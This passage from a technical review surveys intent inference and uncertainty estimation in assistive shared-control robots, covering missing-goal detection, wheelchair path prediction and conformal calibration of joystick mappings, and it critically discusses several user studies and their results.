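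That last condition limits what the robot can learn. To learn a new place to reach, it needs a cost function that measures distance, but to learn pouring, it needs one that also accounts for the cup's tilt. If the cost function cannot represent tilt, more demonstrations will not help. A designer could use a more flexible function, such as a large neural network, but Bobu and colleagues warn that even complex models cannot cover everything people might want. They add that a robot that keeps revising its model to fit new data may overfit to its most recent observations.

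### What the user study found

Zurek and colleagues tested the method with 11 people on three tasks: reaching a goal on the robot's list, reaching a goal that was not on it, and pouring. Participants did each task without assistance, with a standard blending system, and with the confidence-based method. The researchers measured effort (how much input people gave) and error (how far the arm's motion departed from the intended motion).

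When the goal was on the list, the confidence-based method performed about as well as blending. On the two unknown tasks, it did better than blending on both effort and error because it did not pull the arm towards a wrong goal. Since this advantage comes from not interfering, the method can at best match an arm that gives no help on an unknown task. It can do better only after the robot has learned the task. Zurek and colleagues report that the robot did learn new skills and could then assist with them.

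The study took place entirely in simulation, and 11 people are too few to show how β varies between users. This variation matters because the method cannot easily tell an unsteady person from a person with a new goal. Suppose someone with a strong tremor wants the left cup, and the tremor adds 8 to the cost of the motion. The robot estimates a β of 0.25, the same as for the person who wanted the bowl, and gives no help. It might also try to learn a new task from the tremor. This mistake is safer than pulling towards the wrong cup, but it withholds help from the people who need it most. Comparing β with the same person's usual value should work better than using one threshold for everyone.

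*SARI* presents an alternative that does not use β. Its robot learns to assist from repeated interactions with a person, without a predefined list of tasks. A separate learned component, called a discriminator, measures how confident the robot should be in that assistance, and the robot returns control when its confidence about what the person wants is low. Because the system learns from earlier sessions, it may come to treat a steady habit or a regular tremor as familiar.

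The opposite error occurs when a listed goal happens to fit the motion well. Bobu and colleagues consider this the more fundamental limitation, because the robot mistakes a missing goal for slight noise in the person's input. Suppose the two cups are 30 centimetres ahead and 10 to either side, as in the feeding-arm example, and the person wants a bowl 40 centimetres straight ahead. With distance as the cost, the extra cost for either cup is only 1.4 centimetres after the hand has moved 15 centimetres, but 8.4 when the hand is level with the cups and 22.5 when it reaches the bowl. Most of the evidence that neither cup is the goal therefore comes in the second half of the reach, when a robot that helps early may already be pulling the hand to one side.

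A longer list of goals makes this worse, because any given motion is more likely to fit one of them. Bobu and colleagues expect that only much more input will solve the problem. Each motion may fit some goal on the list, but eventually no single goal will explain all the motions.

### Entropy does not detect a missing goal

Some recent controllers still measure uncertainty only by how the belief is spread over the listed goals. One is the controller by Genua and colleagues, which weights the operator's input by normalised entropy, the measure of spread described earlier:

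Ĥ = −Σ b(g) · ln b(g) / ln(number of goals)

For two goals with probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02, this is 0.090 / 0.693 (using the unrounded probabilities), or about 0.13, which counts as high confidence. The value is the same for both people in the table above, including the one who wants the bowl.

The controller chooses the arm's motion by minimising a total penalty. It multiplies the penalty for departing from the operator's commanded position by the entropy, Ĥ, and the penalty for being far from the likely goals by 1 − Ĥ. Both penalties are squared distances, otherwise weighted equally. Without obstacles or speed limits, the best position is therefore a weighted average, with 13% of the weight on the operator's position and 87% on the goals. If the operator commands a position at the bowl, 40 centimetres from the left cup, the controller would hold the hand about 5 centimetres from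 the cup.

This result follows from the formula, but Genua and colleagues do not report such a failure. Their method assumes that the operator's goal is one of a fixed set (six in the experiment), so the experiment did not test what happens when the goal is missing from that set. A designer could add a check on β before the entropy rule, since calculating β for each goal requires only the cost of the motion so far and of the best motions to that goal.

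### Building the list during the task

To reduce the problem of missing goals, Belsare and colleagues built a system that updates the robot's list as the scene changes, using a depth camera on its wrist. An object detector counts the objects in view, a clustering algorithm divides the camera's depth points into that many groups, and the centre of each group becomes a possible goal. In the task with the hidden target, people were significantly faster and gave less input with this system than with the incomplete list, and most preferred it to both alternatives. But the system still depends on a correct count, and the researchers gave it the places where people could put objects down.

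An object can also be the target of several actions. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to list combinations of an object and an action, such as pouring pasta into a pot. A second model picks the combination that best explains how the person has been steering. The system runs the second model several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. If the person accepts, the robot carries out the action by itself.

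In the CASPER study, 13 people used a mobile robot for tasks with several steps. They succeeded in 88.9% of trials with CASPER and 76.4% when they steered without help. Two older methods did much worse than no help. One inferred the target from how close the gripper was and succeeded in 40.3% of trials, and the other used Bayesian updates and succeeded in 45.0%. CASPER gave both methods the type of action, so they only had to choose the object. In a separate test on recorded steering, the older methods predicted that the person wanted to pour pasta into a sweetener box because the gripper had moved closer to it. Some of CASPER's advantage therefore comes from common sense about likely actions, not from a better list of options.

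Agreement between answers has a similar weakness to a normalised belief. If the first model leaves out what the person wants, the second can still choose the same wrong option every time. Asking for confirmation prevents the robot from acting on that mistake, but it interrupts the person. Users in the later particle-filter study complained about such interruptions.

That study, *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, has a language model keep proposing goals during the task. Proposals that mean the same thing count as one goal, and a goal's starting probability depends on how often the model proposed it. The system stops adding goals when the following estimate reaches 0.95:

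coverage = 1 − (goals proposed only once) / (all proposals)

If exactly one of 20 proposals appears only once, coverage is 0.95, so the model's next proposal has an estimated 95% chance of already being on the list. This is not the chance that the person's goal is on the list, because the model may never propose that goal.

The system has other protections against a missing goal. It caps every probability at 0.95. It also gives no help if the person's input points more than 90 degrees away from the robot's planned action for every goal, and the language model uses that information in its next proposals. This test is much weaker than the one based on β because, with one cup to the left of the hand and one to the right, almost any push is within 90 degrees of one of them. The robot's small share of the command is a stronger protection. The robot helps only when its belief in a goal exceeds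 0.8, and even then it supplies a tenth of the command (w = 0.9), so the person can easily override wrong help.

In one scene, the 12 participants did tasks for which the robot had no stored skills. On the first attempt they had to steer the robot through the whole task, and the language model then used the recordings to write code to assist with it. By the third attempt everyone succeeded. SAPS, the blending system that most participants disliked, succeeded about 67% of the time. The particle-filter system had similar success rates and completion times to direct control, but people spent less time operating the joystick. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because participants repeated the tasks only with this system.

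GUIDER also works without a list from the designer. *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation test of the original version, which covers driving a mobile robot as well as grasping. While the person drives, the system projects the robot's current velocity 5, 10 and 30 seconds ahead and raises the probability of map areas where the projected path comes near possible objects. At the chosen area, the arm scans the scene for about 35 seconds. The system then finds objects in the camera image, favours those the gripper could hold, and updates a separate score for each one as the hand moves.

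These scores do not have to add up to one, so all of them can be low at once. When the hand moves slowly towards an object, the update formula raises that object's score only if the hand is within about 22 centimetres of it, and lowers it otherwise. So if the object the person wants is missing from those the robot knows, another object does not automatically look certain, although the score of one close to the hand can still rise by mistake.

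Contreras and colleagues replayed 25 trials by five people and measured stability, the share of time after the first confident prediction that the prediction stayed correct. GUIDER's median stability across the grasping tasks was 94% to 100%, compared with 69% to 100% for Trajectron, an earlier trajectory predictor. In trials where the objects' shapes limited how the gripper could hold them, GUIDER made a confident prediction a median of 23.6 seconds before the end, compared with 7.8 seconds for Trajectron.

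On the real-arm recordings, Kenny and colleagues found that GUIDER settled on the right target after 3.7 seconds on average, 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. Average stability was 96.4%, but it fell to 67.4% for one of several small, similar tea bags. The operator held the arm still for 10 seconds before each step, partly so that the system could analyse the scene, which took 4.9 seconds on average.

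GUIDER can still miss objects in practice. In the original version, if an object starts with a score below 0.05 because it does not stand out in the image or seems hard to grip, its score can never rise above 0.30, however directly the person reaches for it. GUIDER's predictions are also about which object to grasp, so they would not identify a task such as pouring. Neither evaluation used the predictions to assist anyone, so there is no evidence yet on how people would react to wrong help from GUIDER.

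## A wheelchair that predicts a distribution of paths

A robot arm can list likely goals because the person usually wants one of the objects on the table. Goals are harder to list for someone steering a powered wheelchair around a flat, who might want to look out of a window, talk to a person in the hall or just turn round. Even when the destination is obvious, the route may not be, because a driver can pass a table on either side, and can head straight for a doorway or swing wide to line up with it. A wheelchair that helps along the wrong route works against the driver, even if that route leads to the right room.

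A system without a fixed list of goals can learn from recorded driving what people tend to do next and predict the wheelchair's path over the next few seconds.

### Why the average path can hit the obstacle

Suppose a pillar stands in the middle of a corridor. Half of all drivers steer the centre of the wheelchair 0.8 metres to the left of the pillar's centre, and the other half steer it 0.8 metres to the right. An engineer trains a deterministic predictor to output the single path with the smallest average squared error. If it always predicts "left", its error is 0 half the time and 1.6 metres the other half, so the average squared error is 1.28 square metres. If it predicts a path through the middle of the pillar, its error is 0.8 metres every time and the average squared error is 0.64 square metres, so training favours this path even though no driver would take it.

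The problem remains when most drivers choose the same side. If 70% go left, the best single prediction is 32 centimetres left of centre. The pillar is 40 centimetres wide and the wheelchair is 65, so the chair must be at least 52.5 centimetres off centre to get past, and the predicted path would hit the pillar.

As in the earlier case of the arm and the jug, the problem is averaging, but here it happens inside the predictor, before anyone blends commands. Adding a measure of uncertainty does not fix this, because a single bell curve over paths would be wide but would still peak in the pillar. The predictor needs a multimodal distribution, which has several separate peaks, each with its own probability. *Robot Trajectron* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of early neural networks that could generate only one path.

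### Learning clusters of intent from driving data

In *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference*, Zolotas and Demiris (2021) built DiSCVAE, a predictor of this kind for a robotic wheelchair. They define an intention as a goal together with a plan for reaching it, so passing a table on the left is a different intention from passing it on the right.

Ten healthy people with experience of the wheelchair drove it by joystick through three mapped environments, following arrows on a screen. The researchers cut the recordings into about 8,800 two-second sequences. Every sequence contained the joystick commands and the distances to surrounding objects, which laser sensors measured in 360 directions.

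DiSCVAE is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns a sequence x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over a short list of numbers, z. The decoder tries to rebuild the sequence from a sample of z. Training maximises

average of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's output moves away from p(z), a distribution whose form is fixed before the network sees the sequence. This penalty keeps the compressed space orderly enough that the decoder can also produce realistic new sequences from fresh samples.

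DiSCVAE splits z into numbers that stay the same for the whole two seconds, such as those describing a left turn, and numbers that change at every step, such as those describing speed. It groups only the constant numbers into clusters. To generate a possible future, the system picks a cluster, samples the constant numbers from it, and produces joystick commands and laser readings step by step. Samples from different clusters give different kinds of path, and the cluster probabilities show how likely each kind is.

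Nobody labelled the clusters, but several matched recognisable manoeuvres. One contained mostly reversing, and two others corresponded to turning left and right on the spot. The designers had to choose the number of clusters themselves, and they settled on 13 after trying values from 4 to 16 and finding little difference between them.

To check the clusters, the researchers used the wheelchair's measured motion to label each sequence as one of six manoeuvres in either a narrow or a wide space, giving 12 classes. In an environment absent from the training data, DiSCVAE's clusters matched the labels for 33.3% of sequences, compared with 44.9% for a network trained on the labels. In a revised version of the paper, a simple classifier using DiSCVAE's compressed numbers reached 82.3%, and the network trained on the labels reached 56.3%. These scores measure how well a system recognises a manoeuvre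 already under way, which is easier than predicting the next one.

The data also provide little evidence of how drivers differ. One person supplied about two thirds of the sequences, so the clusters may largely reflect that person's habits. A model trained only on this driver's sequences matched the classes slightly more often, at 37.6%, although its test set was different.

### False alarms in replayed drives

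Zolotas and Demiris also tested whether better prediction would reduce unwanted help. They replayed drives by six of the participants and calculated when a shared controller would have changed the driver's command because the predicted path looked unsafe. All six were skilled drivers and had no collisions, so the researchers counted every intervention as a false alarm.

One of the rival predictors was a constant-velocity model, which assumes the wheelchair will keep its current speed and rate of turn. The assumption works well in an open hall but badly near walls. If a driver approaches a wall one metre away at 0.6 metres a second, the model predicts a collision in under two seconds, even if the driver always turns at that point. The other rival was a VRNN, a neural network that also learns from driving data but does not sort it into clusters. All three models predicted the wheelchair's motion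 over the next two seconds.

| Predictor | Average share of a drive with false alarms | Equivalent in a five-minute drive |
|---|---|---|
| DiSCVAE | 12.9% | 39 seconds |
| VRNN | 19.8% | 59 seconds |
| Constant velocity | 24.5% | 74 seconds |

DiSCVAE roughly halved the false alarms of the constant-velocity model. In the revised paper, both learned predictors did significantly better than constant velocity in all three environments. The benefit of the clusters is less certain, because DiSCVAE was significantly better than the VRNN in only one of them. The training data came from two of the three environments.

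Even the best result would be irritating in daily use, because the chair would intervene needlessly for nearly eight seconds of every minute. A low false-alarm rate also does not make a predictor safe, since a system that never intervened would score a perfect 0%. None of the recorded drives contained a collision, so they cannot be used to measure how often each predictor would have missed a real danger.

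Replaying a recorded drive also leaves out the driver's response to the help, as Zolotas and Demiris acknowledge. A real driver who felt the chair brake might push harder, stop or take another route, and the rest of the recording would no longer apply. The recorded drivers were also healthy and experienced, so their drives can't show how the predictor would handle a tremor or a new user's hesitation.

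### Combining habits with a noisy command

*Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) went further and let people steer with the predictor's help. The system starts with a learned prior, a distribution over what the person is likely to do, formed before the latest command arrives. It then updates this prior with the command, which may come from a device as crude as four arrow keys.

The prior comes from a neural network that takes as input the robot's recent motion and a local map of obstacles and possible goals. The researchers first trained it to imitate successful paths. When this network drove a simulated robot without a person, it reached a goal in only 28% of runs, because successful paths contain few examples of recovering from a bad position. They then had the network generate its own future paths and rewarded those that reached a goal without a collision, which raised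 success to 93%. With an added rule that excluded colliding paths, the robot reached a goal in all 100 runs.

With a person steering, each update has four steps. They are given here for motion in one dimension.

1. The network predicts several manoeuvres. Manoeuvre z has a probability α_z, an average velocity μ_z and a variance s_z², which describes how much the velocity varies within that manoeuvre.
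2. The person gives a command u. The robot updates the probabilities α_z with Bayes' rule, as in the standard loop. The likelihood of u under manoeuvre z is the height at u of a bell curve with mean μ_z and variance s_z².
3. Within each manoeuvre, the robot shifts the expected velocity towards the command. The new value is μ_z + K(u − μ_z), where K = s_z² / (s_z² + n²) and n² is the variance of the noise in the input device.
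4. The robot samples paths for each manoeuvre, rules out those that would hit something, and carries out the first step of the most probable safe path.

The new velocity in step 3 equals K × u + (1 − K) × μ_z, which is the earlier blending formula with K as the person's share. Here, however, the robot blends the command with each manoeuvre separately and never averages a left path with a right one.

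Suppose the left and right manoeuvres around the pillar in the corridor are equally likely, each with a sideways velocity of 0.5 metres a second. The standard deviations s and n are both 0.2. The person gives a weak command of 0.1 metres a second to the left. The probability of the left manoeuvre rises to 0.92, K is 0.5, and the robot moves left at 0.3 metres a second. If the robot had averaged the two manoeuvres and then blended the result equally with the command, it would have moved left at only 0.05 metres a second, almost straight at the pillar.

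The formulas handle a noisy device less well in the choice between manoeuvres than within each one. If n rises to 0.6, K falls to 0.1 and the robot rightly relies mostly on its prior within each manoeuvre. But step 2 does not include n, so the probability of the left manoeuvre stays at 0.92. Adding n² to the variance in that step would reduce the probability to 0.56, which better reflects such a weak and unreliable signal. Without this change, the robot could commit to one side on very little evidence when its user has a tremor.

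### Keyboards and brain signals

Twenty-six novices used the arrow keys to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to a target, with distractor targets nearby. They tried direct control, Robot Trajectron V2, and a system that combined hindsight optimisation (the method behind the feeding arm) with virtual forces that pushed the robot away from obstacles.

| Condition | Reached target | Collided | Did not finish |
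|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Hindsight optimisation with virtual forces | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Robot Trajectron V2 | 97.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% |

Robot Trajectron V2 was also faster than both alternatives, and 19 participants preferred it. Only one preferred the hindsight system, which bounced in narrow passages and sometimes pulled the robot towards a distractor. People felt much less safe with the hindsight system than with direct control, although the collision rates were nearly the same. Song and colleagues built the hindsight system themselves, and many of its problems came from the virtual forces, so the result is weak evidence against hindsight optimisation in general.

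The unfinished trials show how a confident prior can work against the user. In some, the person tried to go round an obstacle a different way and the robot overrode the commands. In others, the robot assigned such a high probability to a distractor being the person's goal that it stayed trapped beside it. Song and colleagues trace these failures to the training data. They designed the prior to capture one user's habits, but collecting enough paths from each participant was impractical, so they used 900,000 paths from an automatic route planner. As a result, the robot sometimes blocked movements that the planner would not have made.

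The researchers also tested the system with two monkeys that had electrodes implanted in their brains. A decoder turned the brain signals into velocity commands for a simulated robot. These commands were noisy, which made it hard to steer smoothly round an obstacle.

| Task | Monkeys | Success with assistance | Success with direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle present from the start | 2 | 71.5% | 42.0% |
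| Obstacle appears on the way | 1 | 79.4% | 57.1% |
| Target moves on the way | 1 | 67.4% | 79.7% |

The robot took full control for 150 milliseconds whenever a command was about to cause a collision, so the large gains in the obstacle tasks do not all come from predicting intent. This rule was not tested without the predictor, so the rule's share of the gains is unknown.

When the target moved, assistance made the monkey less successful. If the animal changed direction late, the robot had often already predicted the old target with high confidence, and it overrode the correction. In the update above, high confidence means a small s_z, which makes K small and gives the command little weight. The 2024 version of the system, built for robot arms, had a separate rule that reduced the robot's influence when its direction conflicted with the user's. The newer system relies on its predicted probabilities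 instead, which works only if they accurately reflect how often people change their minds.

### Predicting a change of route

Both systems predict motion over a short period, but a robot can also use a person's input to revise its whole route. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a robot that drives itself along a planned path until the operator takes the joystick. The robot then estimates whether the operator wants a different route. If so, it plans one so that the operator can let go again.

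The robot represents the operator's short-term intent as a cone that starts at its current position and points in the direction of recent motion. In two dimensions, with x as the distance ahead and y as the distance to the side, the cone contains the points where

0 ≤ x ≤ h and |y| ≤ (r/h) · x

A learned policy decides whether to replan and chooses the cone's length h and half-width r. The cone widens with distance because the operator's intent becomes less certain further ahead. The robot finds the collision-free point on the cone's far edge that is nearest the final goal, then plans a path through that point to the goal.

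Zhang and colleagues trained the policy without human data, using artificial paths that passed obstacles on different sides and varied within each route. In simulation, the policy rarely replanned at junctions, where several routes were open, and replanned more often in passages where obstacles left few options. It therefore tended to wait when the operator's intent was ambiguous. But the cone is a single region without probabilities, so it cannot represent a driver who is equally likely to go left or right.

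Ten people aged 21 to 25 used the system to steer a small wheeled robot in a mock search-and-rescue task. They had to find three markers among foam boxes before reaching a final goal. With the learned policy, they used the joystick for 51.6 seconds on average, compared with 130.3 seconds under direct control, and the robot kept 13.2% farther from obstacles. Average completion time fell from 132.1 to 102.4 seconds, but the differences in completion time between conditions were not statistically significant. Everyone used direct control first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

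Most of the reduction in joystick time came from letting the robot drive itself. A simpler version, which replanned at regular intervals whenever the person intervened and made the cone as large as the obstacles allowed, cut joystick time to 57.4 seconds. The learned policy cut it by about six seconds more, a small but statistically significant improvement.

Zhang and colleagues chose a region partly because systems that learn whole paths depend heavily on their training data and need a separate controller to keep the motion safe. They include among these systems a 2026 wheelchair by Casado, Quesada and Demiris, which generates possible paths with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. But the cone takes its direction from recent motion, so it can mislead the robot when an operator suddenly changes course, backs up, or edges forward to look before choosing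 a route. Zhang and colleagues suggest training the policy to replan less readily, which would prevent some of these errors but could make the robot slower to follow a real change of mind.

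## A joystick mapping that measures its own error for each user

The wheelchair and keyboard systems learned from other people's driving or from an automatic planner, so their probabilities could be wrong for the person at the controls. A robot can reduce this problem by checking its predictions against what its own user wants and adjusting its uncertainty estimate as it goes. In *Conformalized Teleoperation*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a seven-joint Kinova JACO arm.

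Their arm needs no mode switching. A neural network takes the two joystick values and the positions of the joints and nearby objects, and outputs a velocity for each of the seven joints. One push can therefore extend the arm and turn the wrist at the same time, based on how people moved the arm from that position in the training data.

The network learns from recorded motions, each paired with the joystick input that should produce it. The researchers generated these inputs with a fixed rule that set the two joystick values to the hand's movement in the x and y directions. Real users may have other habits, such as pushing the stick forward to raise the hand. The network still outputs seven definite velocities for such a push, even if the resulting motion is very different from what the user intended.

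### Sizing an interval from past errors

Zhao and colleagues wanted the network to output an interval for each velocity, with a coverage of 90%. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the intervals contain what the person wanted. Conformal prediction reaches a chosen coverage by using past errors to set the width. (The drone case uses a relative of it to set collision margins.)

Suppose the robot has recorded 99 errors in predicting one joint's velocity and sorted them by size. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th recorded error, so an interval that extends that far on either side of the prediction has a 90% chance of containing the true velocity. This holds however inaccurate the network is, because larger recorded errors make the interval wider.

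The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Joystick inputs don't meet this condition, because each input resembles the one before it and people learn, tire and change their approach. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) removed the condition by adjusting the interval width after each hit or miss. Zhao and colleagues combined this update with a network that predicts its own intervals. The combined method, adaptive conformal quantile regression, has four steps.

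1. The network predicts an interval as well as a value. For the upper limit, training charges 0.95 for every unit by which the limit falls short of the true velocity and 0.05 for every unit by which it overshoots. The cheapest limit is the one that the true velocity exceeds 5% of the time. The lower limit works the same way in reverse.

2. The robot scores its past errors. If the network predicted 0.10 for one joint, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.14, and the user wanted 0.20, the upper part of the interval was 0.04 wide and needed to be 0.10. The score for that joint is 0.10 / 0.04 = 2.5. The robot keeps the largest score among the seven joints.

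3. The robot multiplies the next interval by a factor large enough to have covered a fraction 1 − α(now) of the past cases. Once it learns whether the interval contained the motion the user wanted, it applies the update

   α(next) = α(now) + γ(α − miss)

Here α is the target miss rate of 0.1, γ is a step size of 0.005, and "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. A miss lowers α(now) by 0.0045, which tends to widen the interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

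4. The robot combines the seven widths into a single number, the square root of the sum of their squares, and flags the input if that number exceeds a threshold. The arm could then stop or ask the user for help, but Zhao and colleagues did not test any such response.

### Coverage before and after calibration

Steps 2 and 3 calibrate the network to a particular user. Without them, its intervals often failed to contain the motion the user wanted.

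| Task | Coverage before calibration | Coverage after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Cup grasping, two grasps in the training data | 52.7% | 92.6% |
| Cup grasping, imprecise training data | 40.2% | 93.8% |
| Reaching, user who takes direct paths | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| Reaching, user who takes indirect paths | 68.8% | 90.2% |
| Reaching, imprecise training data | 99.4% | 89.0% |
| Reaching, unfamiliar joystick habits | Under 10% | Improved, but below 90% |

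Calibration can also narrow an interval. In the fifth row, the original intervals were wider than necessary, and calibration cut their average width by a quarter.

The low figures before calibration are probably due partly to how the table counts hits, and not only to differences between users. Step 1 aims for 90% coverage of each joint separately, but the table counts a hit only if all seven joints are inside their intervals at once. If the joint errors were independent, that would happen only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Real joint errors are correlated, so the effect is smaller.

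The last row is the best test of a mismatch between network and user. Three people watched replays of a recorded reach and clicked on a screen to show how they would have moved the joystick at each step. A fourth, simulated user followed a rule based on the hand's movement in the z and y directions. For the person whose habits were furthest from the training data, the arm flagged every input after the first. The flags fairly reflected how unreliable the mapping was for this person, but an arm that stopped at every flag would be unusable.

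The three people had technical expertise but had never operated a robot this way. The researchers produced the data for all the other results in the table. One researcher played both the direct and the indirect user in the reaching task, and the person who supplied the calibration data in the first row had also supplied training data. The researchers replayed recorded motions as if a user were in control, so nobody steered the arm with the calibrated network. The study therefore shows that the intervals can adapt to unfamiliar data, but not how much real users vary or whether the flag would help them.

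Zhao and colleagues checked whether the flag picks out the worst predictions. In every task, average error was higher at flagged inputs than at unflagged ones. The differences were statistically significant, but some were very small. For the user who took direct paths, the average error was 0.007 at flagged inputs and 0.006 elsewhere. With thousands of time steps, even a difference this small is significant, and the test wrongly treats consecutive steps as independent. The researchers also chose a different flag threshold for each task, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.2 and then 0.4 for the people with unfamiliar habits.

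### Ensembles as an alternative

A common alternative is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to be similar where there is plenty of training data and to differ where there is little, so the spread of the outputs gives a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble needs no feedback from the user but has no coverage guarantee.

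Zhao and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble of five networks. On the arm, the ensemble's intervals always contained the intended motion, but they were far too wide to be useful. In the reaching task with the direct user, their average width was 1.675 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.018 for the calibrated intervals. In a simple grid-navigation task, the ensemble's intervals were too narrow and covered only 57% to 82% of the intended moves.

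These results are stronger evidence for calibration than against ensembles. The ensemble's interval was fixed at one standard deviation on either side of its average prediction and was not adjusted to reach 90%. Conformal prediction can rescale the output of any predictor, including an ensemble, but the study did not test the two together.

Intervals can also come from ordinary regression statistics. *Context-Based Echo State Networks with Prediction Confidence for Human-Robot Shared Control* (Amirshirzad, Eren and Oztop, 2024) used such an interval to set the person's share of control, w, a step that Zhao and colleagues left for later work. In simulation, this reduced the person's workload compared with a fixed share. Another neural model tested in the study assigned high confidence to a path that fell far from its required point. An arbitration rule based on that model's confidence would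 have given the robot more control when the prediction was wrong.

### How much the guarantee is worth

Gibbs and Candès proved that after T steps, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T · γ)

where α₁ is the starting value of α(now). The proof makes no assumptions about the user. It relies on the fact that α(now) can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so the next prediction can't miss and α(now) rises again. Since every miss lowers α(now) by a fixed amount and every hit raises it by a fixed amount, a limit on how far it can drift is also a limit on the number of surplus misses.

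With α and α₁ both 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the bound is 0.905 / (0.005 · T), or 181 / T. The last column of the table gives the time a person would need to label that many steps, at the 7 to 10 seconds per label that Zhao and colleagues recorded.

| Steps | Largest possible deviation | Possible miss rate | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 517 percentage points | 0% to 100% | 4 to 6 minutes |
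| 100 | 181 points | 0% to 100% | 12 to 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 18.1 points | 0% to 28.1% | 1.9 to 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 8.2% to 11.8% | 19 to 28 hours |

The first two rows give the lengths of the two motions that the three people labelled. The bound rules out nothing at these lengths, because even an arm that missed at every step would satisfy it until step 202. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is asymptotic while robot tasks are short. The good coverage in their experiments shows how the method performed there, and the theorem provides almost no further assurance.

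A larger γ tightens the bound. With γ = 0.05, the deviation after 1,000 steps is at most 1.9 points instead of 18.1. But three misses in a row at the start would then make the interval infinite, compared with 23 when γ is 0.005. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept α(now) fairly stable in their experiments, which included years of daily stock prices. There is no particular reason that value should suit a reach that lasts 35 steps.

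Some of this instability is unavoidable, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) showed in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. They considered methods that keep the long-run miss rate within a constant times 1/Tᵇ of its target on any sequence of data. The update above, with its fixed step size, has b = 1. They proved that when b is at most ½, a method can meet this requirement and still do about as well at each step as ordinary conformal prediction does on well-behaved data. When b is above ½, controlling the average miss rate this strictly makes coverage at individual steps less accurate. At b = 1, these errors never vanish, even if the user behaves consistently. Their algorithm runs ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the average miss rate is about to leave the permitted range.

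For short tasks, a designer might prefer a limit on misses that applies from the first step. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studied a rule under which misses may never exceed 10% of the steps so far. A single miss in the first nine steps would break the rule, so the first nine intervals must include every possible outcome. In a 35-step reach, the intervals would tell the arm nothing for the first quarter of the movement and could miss at most three times after that. Liu proved that even a predictor that knows the exact probabilities needs some extra width, because chance alone produces runs of misses.

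### Misses at the wrong moment

Coverage is an average, so an interval with 90% coverage can still be unreliable at the moments that matter. If a tenth of the steps in a task belong to the final grasp and every miss occurs there, coverage is 90% overall and zero during the grasp. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives the extreme example of an algorithm that ignores the data yet meets the same kind of long-run guarantee. It outputs the widest possible interval for 90% of the steps and a zero-width interval for the rest. Zhao and colleagues report coverage only as an average over all steps, so their figures do not show when the misses occurred.

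With a finite amount of data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input unless its intervals include everything. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) compromise by dividing situations into groups and calibrating each one separately, so a simulated vehicle gets wider prediction regions in some conditions than in others. Their method predicts how the machine will move rather than what a person wants, but the same idea could give an arm one set of intervals near the cup and another in open space.

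*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends the update by Gibbs and Candès to groups that can overlap, such as "near the cup" and "moving slowly". Each group has its own adjustment, and the robot adds up the adjustments for all the groups the current input belongs to. The main drawback is the time it needs. If one step in ten is near the cup, a run of 10,000 steps has only 1,000 such steps, and a separate copy of the original update for those steps would have the 18-point bound again.

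Calibration can instead use whole tasks. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, give each recorded task a single score, taken from its worst moment, and apply ordinary conformal prediction to those scores. For a joystick mapping, nine recorded tasks would be enough for a 90% target. A tenth task is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so there is a 90% chance that its worst moment is no worse than the worst of the other nine. If so, the interval would contain the intended motion at every step, including the grasp. This suits short tasks much better than a bound that needs thousands of steps. However, the intervals would be wider, and the guarantee would no longer hold if the user's behaviour changed after the recordings.

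### Finding out what the user wanted

To count a miss, the robot has to know the motion the user intended, which is what it is trying to predict. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people an arm movement and asking which input they would have given, so the right answer was known in advance. This works for a calibration session before use, although a person's click on a screen may differ from what they do with a real joystick. During ordinary use, the robot usually has no such answer to learn from.

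The same group addressed this in a follow-up. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, studied a robot that works by itself while a person occasionally corrects it. It changes its intervals only at steps where it receives a correction, using the update

q(next) = q(now) + (γ / p) · (miss − α)

Here q sets the width of the interval directly, and p is the probability of feedback at that step. If the person gives feedback a fifth of the time, each observed miss or hit counts five times as much. Using q instead of α avoids the infinite intervals that the earlier method can produce after a run of misses.

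The robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. In a simulated task, the expert changed where the robot should put a cup. The share of steps in which the robot received help rose from about 20% to about 60% as soon as the goal changed, but stayed near 30% when the robot used an ensemble instead. The interval method's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while the ensemble's peaked at 1.0 and ended at 0.4. In a test with a real arm wiping a whiteboard, the robot asked for more help when the expert switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. After retraining, it reproduced the zigzag more clearly than the ensemble version did.

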